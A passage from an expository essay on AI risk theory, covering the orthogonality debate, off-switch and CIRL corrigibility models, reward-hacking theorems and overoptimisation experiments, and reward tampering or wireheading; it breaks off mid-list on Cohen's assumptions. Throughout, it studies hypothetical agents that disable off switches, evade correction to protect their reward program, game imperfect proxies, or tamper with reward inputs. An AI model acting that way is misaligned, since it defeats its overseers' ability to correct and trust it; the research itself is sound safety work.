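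The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that the program can have both thoughts, but that only one of them is of any use to it. To decide whether a different goal would be better, it needs a standard for "better", and until it changes its goal, the only standard it has is the goal it started with. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will judge each choice by how many paperclips it leads to, so it will nearly always keep its current goal.

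Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, in Sweden. The machine reflects on its goal and gives it up, because obeying will result in more paperclips.

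This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. Seeing that an off switch exists helps the program win at Go, but concluding that other things matter more doesn't. Even the general takes her wider view in order to win the war, an aim she has not questioned. Instrumental intelligence can therefore be broad enough to be dangerous without leading the machine to a better goal, and "intelligence" can keep that one meaning throughout the risk argument.

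Häggström admits, however, that his reply assumes a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute. They could still be right if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Even if all three claims were true, humans might not be safe, because the correct morality might not favour human survival. Müller and Cannon also accept that possibility.

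The orthogonality thesis survives this exchange only as a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. The criticism is fair, and Häggström's paperclip maximiser doesn't answer it. People have many half-formed goals and revise them without referring to a single overriding goal. A machine that learned from human writing might be similar, and then reflection could change its goals, for better or worse.

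Although the title of their final section says that there is no sound argument yet, Müller and Cannon also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and say that this is perhaps a catastrophic risk. Their objection concerns superintelligence, and a misspecified objective could kill a great many people without superintelligence.

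### A machine that has to ask

A machine might understand what people want without caring about it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that designers try to build a machine whose goal is to do what people want, but which starts out uncertain about what that is. The machine would then treat an instruction, a shout of alarm or someone reaching for the off switch as evidence about its own objective.

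In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when this uncertainty would remove a machine's instrumental reason to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is whatever the result is worth to the person, and being off is worth zero.

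Suppose the cleaning robot finds loose papers on the office floor. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −40 if they are notes she needs. The robot estimates a 10 per cent chance that they are notes.

- Throwing them away at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- If it waits, the owner approves when the papers are rubbish and switches it off when they are not, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

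Waiting beats acting by 4, the expected loss that the owner's veto prevents (0.1 × 40). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting beats the next best option by either the expected gain from the cases where the action is good or the expected loss from the cases where it is bad, whichever is smaller. In this example, the gain is 9 and the loss is 4. Both are above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, so it has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

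The result depends on the owner knowing something that the robot doesn't. The robot accepts her veto because it can learn from her decision whether the papers matter. If a faulty fuse instead cut the robot's power half the time, whatever the papers were, waiting would be worth only half of 5, and the robot would do better to act before the power failed.

As the robot becomes more confident, it has less to learn from its owner. The table keeps the payoffs the same and changes only the robot's estimate of the probability that the papers are notes. The last column assumes the owner sometimes decides wrongly, and is equally likely to do so whether the papers are notes or rubbish. It gives the highest error rate at which waiting is still at least as good as acting.

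| Chance that the papers are notes | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Advantage of waiting | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.995 | 9.999 | 0.004 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, an owner who makes one mistake in a thousand is already too unreliable for the robot to consult. In the last row, the robot is certain, so it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect owner, and any chance of a mistake gives it a reason to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the pattern is the same.

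Sometimes the robot would be right to ignore the person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain about the papers would treat its owner much as the car treats the toddler.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want doesn't know what to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance. A robot that is too certain, and knows that people are irrational, has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra caution sacrifices more usefulness when the robot has more actions to choose between, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the idea to a system that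 can do almost anything. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only through her decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

Still, the game is a good counterexample to the claim that a goal-directed machine must resist its makers. It also makes Pinker's hope concrete, since the machine pays attention to what people mean because its designers gave it a goal that makes this information useful.

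### When the machine doubts the wrong things

The designers still have to tell the robot what to be uncertain about, and they can get that wrong too. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests what happens when they do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of a machine that helps a person whose goals it has to learn. The off-switch game is a simple case.)

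In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1, and a risky one, which is worth 2 if the person has one set of preferences and −50 if she has another. The two sets are equally likely, and the robot is uncertain which is correct, as Russell recommends. But there is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 under the first set of preferences and 54 under the second.

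Nothing the person says can help, because the faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it thinks her preferences are. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the loss is real, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however she plays it.

Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot can decide whether to obey. An order to shut down may convince it that she has the second set of preferences. Its faulty calculation would then make the risky action look even better, because the robot's uncertainty doesn't extend to the sign.

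Carey then changes the example so that the robot has to shut down on command. The person asks for the safe action and then orders a shutdown, which stops the robot if it is faulty. This raises the expected value to 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the command works if it can find a route around it.

A bonus for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either. If the bonus is large, even a robot with nothing wrong with it switches itself off instead of working. If the bonus exactly matches the reward the robot would otherwise have earned, its behaviour depends on small details. For example, it will avoid shutdown if it can put the switch's parts to slightly better use.

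A wrong prior (the probabilities the machine starts with) can do the same damage as a wrong sign. If the cleaning robot starts out certain that loose papers are rubbish, it can only interpret the owner's objection as a mistake. A wrong model of the person can have a similar effect. Suppose the robot correctly estimates a 10 per cent chance that the papers are notes, but believes the owner is wrong a third of the time when in fact she never is. It then values waiting at about 4.7 and acting at 5, so it throws the papers away without asking.

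Misspecification has therefore moved from the objective to the robot's beliefs about it. This is still an improvement, because beliefs can be further off before they cause harm. In the table, a robot that put the chance of notes at 1 per cent when it was really 10 per cent would still consult a careful owner. The robot goes wrong when it all but rules out the truth, or badly underestimates the person. Carey thinks such errors are quite realistic, since no machine can reason about every possible world and set of values, and its designers will have to rely on approximations.

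Even with the right prior, a helpful machine may have good reasons to avoid being switched off. The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* and find that an AI whose only aim is to assist may then avoid the switch. For example, the cleaning robot might have seen the owner file copies of her notes that morning, which she has since forgotten. If it asked, she would stop it needlessly. Disobeying her would help in this case, but she couldn't tell the robot's behaviour apart from that of a robot that was wrong about the papers.

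*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down properly under four conditions. One is that people never ask for a shutdown when they don't need one, and another is that the machine knows everything those people have observed. Neither condition holds reliably in a real office, let alone a government.

These results all concern idealised agents that calculate expected values exactly, and nobody builds language models that way. They show which incentives a design would create, but not how often a trained system would follow them. Carey's practical lesson doesn't depend on the idealisation, though. People need an off switch most when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't rely on the machine having the right goals, the right prior and the right model of its makers. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers could rigorously verify, attached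 to a machine with no incentive to remove it. Carey considers such a design quite feasible but doesn't supply one.

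## Why does maximising an imperfect measure go wrong?

The stories about paperclips and smiles rely on a single-minded machine that nobody can stop, but a more general argument relies on mathematics. It begins with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings, even though the admissions officers presumably knew what the ratings were for.

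Goodhart's law implies that optimising a proxy will eventually stop helping, but it doesn't predict how much harm will follow. Researchers have tried to work that out with theorems and experiments.

### A budget with something missing

Suppose the office robot has 100 hours a month to divide between cleaning and fire safety (testing smoke alarms and keeping the exits clear). The owners value both, but each extra hour of either job is worth less than the one before. Let the value of each job be the square root of the hours spent on it, so 25 hours are worth 5 and 100 hours are worth 10. The robot's reward depends only on cleaning. At first the robot cleans for 10 hours a month, and training gradually increases that.

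| Hours of cleaning | Hours of fire safety | Reward (cleaning only) | True value (both jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the reward and the true value rise together, because the office was dirty and the ninetieth hour of fire safety achieved very little. The true value peaks when the robot splits its time evenly between cleaning and fire safety. By 90 hours of cleaning, the true value has fallen back to its starting level, and any further cleaning leaves the owners worse off than when the robot began. The reward measures cleaning accurately throughout, since the office keeps getting cleaner.

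Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people care about, and people's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The robot's proxy counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot pushes the proxy as high as it will go. People's utility then eventually falls below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

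1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded.)
2. At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

The result holds for any method the robot uses and any attributes the designers leave out. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, as in the office.

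The second condition determines how much the owners can lose. In the table, fire safety can't be worth less than zero, so the total never drops below 10. But suppose each job is worth the natural logarithm of its hours instead of the square root. Halving the time spent on fire safety then reduces its value by about 0.7, however little time is left. An even split is worth 7.8, a split with 99 hours of cleaning is worth 4.6, and one with 99.99 hours is worth about zero. The total keeps falling without limit as the time spent on fire safety approaches zero. The robot and its reward are the same as before, and the loss is unlimited only because the owners now need some fire safety.

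Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration shows a real loss, but hardly a catastrophe. A website's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy is the sum of the first two, maximising it perfectly leaves them at about 7 each and the others at zero, for a utility of about 14.

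The theorem assumes that people choose the proxy once and never change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens when people can revise it at regular intervals. At each revision, the new proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most, meaning those where a little more resource would add the most utility. In the office, with 10 hours of cleaning, another hour of cleaning adds about 0.16 to utility and another hour of fire safety adds about 0.05, so a reward for cleaning alone works for now. At 50 hours the two are equal, and the owners should stop the robot or change its reward. Repeating this process guarantees improvement at each step until the most important attributes matter equally.

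The guarantee has conditions too. The robot must be efficient, meaning it destroys nothing without gaining some proxy value in return. If it might destroy an attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe policy in their model is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy, and it must not interfere with their ability to revise it. The proof thus assumes Wiener's conditions. They make the fourth link in the chain, whether people can correct the error in time, at least as important as the first.

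### Could a better proxy avoid the problem?

Skalse and colleagues worked out when designers can find a proxy that is incomplete but harmless. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) where the first scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is another cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The kitchen it ignores is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so it never ranks a less valuable result above a more valuable one.

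This good news no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 60 per cent and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with a probability of 50 per cent and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy, which rewards only the attic and bedroom, gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. The first policy scores higher even though it is much worse, because the proxy ignores the kitchen. This can happen however small the first policy's lead on the proxy is, since probabilities can differ by any amount.

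Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a set of policies includes some policy together with all the slight variations on it, a proxy can be unhackable on that set only if it scores every policy the same, which makes it useless, or ranks them all exactly as the true reward does, in which case nothing is misspecified. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do well by the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness.

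They also proved that for any finite list of policies, some proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from that result. It also extends the first theorem to world models, showing that a system that plans with an imperfect model of the world will almost inevitably rank some policies in the wrong order, even when the reward is correct. An imperfect model that avoids these errors is not guaranteed to exist even for a finite list of policies, but the paper derives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan while keeping the resulting mistakes small.

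These results are less alarming than they sound because a single reversed pair, however small or harmless, makes a proxy hackable, just as it makes an objective misspecified. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because it would give a low score to a robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is unlikely to do this by accident. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem rules out a proof of safety based on the proxy alone, but designers could still rely on limits to what the system can do or how hard it optimises.

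### What happens when machines push harder

To find out how often proxies fail, researchers have to measure the true reward, which they usually can't do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this problem by replacing people with a large "gold" model and treating its scores as the true reward. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned to predict its choices from up to 90,000 comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

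They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning retrains the model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *R* is the average gold score minus the starting model's average. The distance *d* between the optimised model and the starting model is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and average this over the optimised model's answers. The constant α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the gains shrink.

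With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2.5 and returns to zero at *d* = 5. For this method the KL divergence is close to log *n* − 1, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers and the whole gain is lost at about 200 billion. Best-of-*n* is therefore a fairly safe way to use a bad proxy, because it optimises so weakly. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, since each step starts from where the last one ended.

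Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 2 above average on the gold score. Half the apparent gain is illusory, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from the proxy becoming inaccurate on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers have become too long.

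Larger proxy models and more data made the fall less steep. Fresh feedback should also help. If developers use it to train a new proxy at each of *k* stages, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, assuming for simplicity that α and β stay the same. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the proxy.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse when trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulations (road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin treatment and an Atari game) and trained neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and therefore hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller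 networks.

In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten people's journeys and the proxy was the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the motorway, but larger ones learned to park it on the slip road so that it never slowed the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the people in the parked car never arrived.

These failures were sharp, but not all were severe. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, so the larger network failed by giving a patient safer but more expensive care. In the COVID simulation, it imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been politically unpopular. Calling these outcomes worse is defensible, but they are weak evidence that greater capability turns small errors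 in an objective into disasters.

The two experiments also gave different results on the effect of capability. Gao and colleagues found that a language model five times larger gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, though they tried only two sizes. A larger network may do more harm mainly when the harmful strategy takes skill to find, as it did on the slip road, and a model that can already write long answers needs no extra skill to write longer ones.

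Both experiments are dated, since they used language models of the GPT-3 generation and small networks in simulators, but later work has mostly extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that automatic checkers have the same weakness, because a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

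Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, which was how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. In their model, the true gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, *K* is the permitted KL divergence (Gao's *d* squared), *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers relevant to a given question. The gain depends on whichever of the two terms is smaller. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, the data contain no more information about what people want, and further optimisation can only exploit the proxy's errors.

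Because of the logarithm, more data raises the ceiling slowly. With *p* equal to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 38 per cent. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted pattern closely. The theory is also mildly encouraging, because it shows that for any amount of optimisation there is a proxy for which the gain levels off instead of collapsing, so the fall in Gao's curves is common but not inevitable.

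### Why the largest errors matter most

An optimiser searches for the highest scores, so a proxy's rare, very large errors matter more than its average error. Developers usually try to limit the damage with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so.

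Suppose a model sometimes produces answers that the proxy mistakenly scores very highly. The table compares heavy-tailed error, where the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, with light-tailed error, where it is e<sup>−*t*</sup>, which shrinks far faster as *t* grows. Each row describes a model that has learned to produce such answers just often enough to raise its average score by at least 10.

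| Scores the model aims for | How often it gets them | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

If the reward's errors have a light tail, the model incurs a penalty of about 10 for departing from the starting model, whatever strategy it uses. If they have a heavy tail, it can make the penalty arbitrarily small by targeting rarer and more extreme errors. It then behaves almost exactly like the starting model and receives a far higher reward without being any more useful.

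The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is misleading here. Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that optimising brings no more true value than not optimising at all. Such a failure wastes the money spent on training, but it need not harm anyone.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at two real reward models, both open and fairly small. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Producing the search's highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, and they warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, because quantities such as financial returns are known to be.

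Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation can raise true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. This seems to contradict the falling curves in Gao's experiments, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there are not independent. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero, yet the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives another simple case, in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand.

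Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but the cap can itself be a misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to lose a little money rather than all of it.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers choose a proxy because it works on the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this to give a more practical definition of reward hacking than Skalse's. It starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible and ignores trivial reversals.

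Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys among human drivers, who hardly ever park on a slip road for ever. The correlation fails once the optimised car does something they don't do. The obvious remedy is to let the system improve on the base policy without straying far from it, and Laidlaw and colleagues proved how much this guarantees:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

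Both gains are in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the base policy, and *r* is the correlation between the two rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the system has moved from the base policy, and it rises very steeply when the system does things the base policy almost never did. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25.

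They apply χ² to the situations a system ends up in as well as to its individual actions. Including situations matters in their insulin simulation, where the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money, unlike in Pan's description. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many doses it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

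The table gives the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | Usual KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
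| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every system did much worse than the policy it was meant to improve when there was no limit, but did better with the χ² penalty. These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each test, which is harder to find when a designer can't measure the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves that the corrected version isn't hackable in Laidlaw's sense.

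The penalty also limits improvement. In the traffic and insulin tests, the penalised system achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic test it achieved about 11 per cent, presumably because the best policy was very unlike the base policy. The guarantee covers only systems that stick to behaviour the base policy shows at least occasionally. It is therefore of little use to people who want an AI to cure diseases or design new machines, because no base policy has shown that behaviour.

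### From some loss to disaster

It is now fairly clear that optimising hard for an imperfect proxy tends to do some harm. The stronger claim that it leads to disaster depends on three assumptions in the budget example.

Maximising a proxy is more dangerous when its designers left out something people can't do without. Most proxies leave out a lot, but losing much of it entirely, such as the diversity of content on a website, would be bad but survivable. Losing breathable air or human control over important decisions, however, could ruin everything else.

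The example also assumes that the robot can take resources from the things it ignores. If a separate team with its own budget looked after fire safety, a robot built to maximise cleanliness couldn't harm the alarms. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a single constraint connects everything people value, and the robot can trade any of it away. That is a fair description of a machine that runs the world but a poor one of a chatbot or a traffic controller, which can still do damage, but only to things within its reach.

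The lack of a limit on optimisation matters most. Under the logarithmic version of the office, going from 99 to 99.99 hours of cleaning destroys all the remaining value but raises the robot's reward by only 0.05. Because the worst damage comes from the least rewarding part of the optimisation, even a modest penalty can prevent it. If the owners subtract 0.07 from the reward for every hour the robot moves away from its original routine, it stops at 51 hours of cleaning, almost exactly the best split. They would have to be lucky or well informed to choose that penalty, because 0.05 lets the robot go all the way to 100 hours and 0.16 stops it from changing anything.

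Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established that power-seeking makes slight misspecification potentially catastrophic. Some theoretical work has since come closer to establishing this. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Marklund and others in which an agent that optimises for outcomes and can choose from a very large number of them performs catastrophically with high probability. But an agent that can choose freely from so many outcomes already has most of the power that the classic scenarios assumed.

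The theorems therefore assume a competent optimiser with an incomplete list of what people value, which is more believable than a single-minded genie, but they still require great power and weak correction. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves from their experiments may break down for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reassuring result would also fail for such systems, because it covers only a robot that leaves people free to change its objective.

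## Would an AI seize control of its own reward?

A machine that maximises a proxy may leave the measuring equipment alone, but a more capable one might interfere with it. Even a perfectly written objective would then not guarantee that the machine did what its makers wanted.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep. The lever gave them the pleasure that normally comes with food, but not the nourishment. Science fiction writers later imagined people with similar wires in their heads, and "wireheading" came to mean obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its source.

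The dopamine drip also involves direct stimulation of pleasure, but the machine does this to people. In wireheading proper, the machine acts on the reward number that its own software receives. The two overlap when people supply the reward. If the cleaning robot's reward were its owners' approval, drugging them until they approved of everything would count as both. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something milder by influencing users' emotions to get more "likes".

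Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and changes the incoming signals however the agent chooses. Their agents are ideal reasoners that no computer could run.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that it has a delusion box. If it programs the box to output 1, it can expect a reward of at least *p*. If it ignores the box, it can expect an average reward of *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, or at most *pr* + (1 − *p*) overall. Using the box is better once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that would average 0.5 by ignoring the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that would average 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Increasing the reward for ignoring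 the box raises this threshold, but an agent that is sure enough will still use the box unless ignoring it earns the maximum reward.

An agent built to predict its inputs would also use the box, by making it output something easy to predict. Of the four types of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly, because it would learn nothing from a signal it had programmed itself.

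### Rewriting the reward or faking the evidence

The cleaning robot could tamper with its reward in two ways. It could rewrite the program that converts the dirt count into a reward so that it always outputs the maximum. Or it could tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. Everitt and colleagues call the first reward function tampering and the second input tampering. Turning to face the wall is a borderline case, since any useful robot has to turn its camera.

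They illustrate the first problem with a small grid game in which a robot pushes objects into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the reward program has the signs reversed, so each rock adds 1 to the reward and each diamond subtracts 1. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the program. The robot can also flip either sign by standing on a particular square. Suppose the room contains two rocks and one diamond, and only the final contents of the goal area count.

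| Plan | Reward by the program in force at the end | Reward by the present program | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user, then collect the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and collect both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Flip the diamond's sign and collect everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary reward maximiser tampers, because flipping the sign leads to a reward of 3. Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to a 2007 design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the robot judges every future by its current reward program. The robot then gains nothing by flipping the sign, because its current program still counts the diamond as a loss.

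But this robot has a new reason to avoid the user. If the user corrected its program, it would collect diamonds, which its present program rates at −1, so it goes round the user and collects the rocks. The design removes the incentive to rewrite the reward program but leaves an incentive to preserve it, including its mistakes. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that agents would protect their goals in this way.

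We can solve this problem by also making the robot plan as if its present program would stay in force forever. It then has no reason to avoid the user's correction, and once corrected it collects the diamond. The drawback is that it won't protect its reward program from accidents either.

In a second game, the robot can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and neither version has a reason not to, because its present program will count the pictures as real diamonds. To prevent this, Hibbard, whose proposal for machines that learn to recognise happiness had started the smiley-face debate, suggested basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. After the robot sticks a picture to its lens, its model still shows an empty goal area, so the picture earns it nothing. Hibbard calls this "the natural way to avoid wireheading" in *Wireheading, the Delusion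 Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He accepts that it requires an accurate model, but points out that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

The harder part is getting the reward program to read the robot's beliefs. Suppose the numbers (0.9, 0.1) inside the robot mean that it is 90 per cent sure the diamond is in place. If further training changed the encoding so that (0.1, 0.9) meant the same thing, an unchanged reward program would encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues say only that such beliefs are interpretable in principle.

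The robot in the off-switch game suggests another way to avoid this problem. It is uncertain about what people want, but it aims to achieve it and treats their feedback as evidence. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, its only reason to interfere with that evidence is to make it more informative. Such interference is mostly welcome, though it could include forcing its owner to answer questions.

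So even an ideal planner need not tamper with its reward. But these designs are theoretical, and Everitt and colleagues left it to others to turn them into practical training methods. The designs also prevent only tampering, so a robot that never touches its reward program can still pursue a badly written reward.

### A fortress around a camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They start by supposing that the designers have a perfect measure, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera pointed at the box reads the number, which the agent receives as its reward.

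The agent's experience fits two explanations. Its reward might equal the number on the box or the number that the camera sees, and so far the two have always agreed. Cohen goes through six assumptions about what happens next in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
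2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay a small price for useful information.
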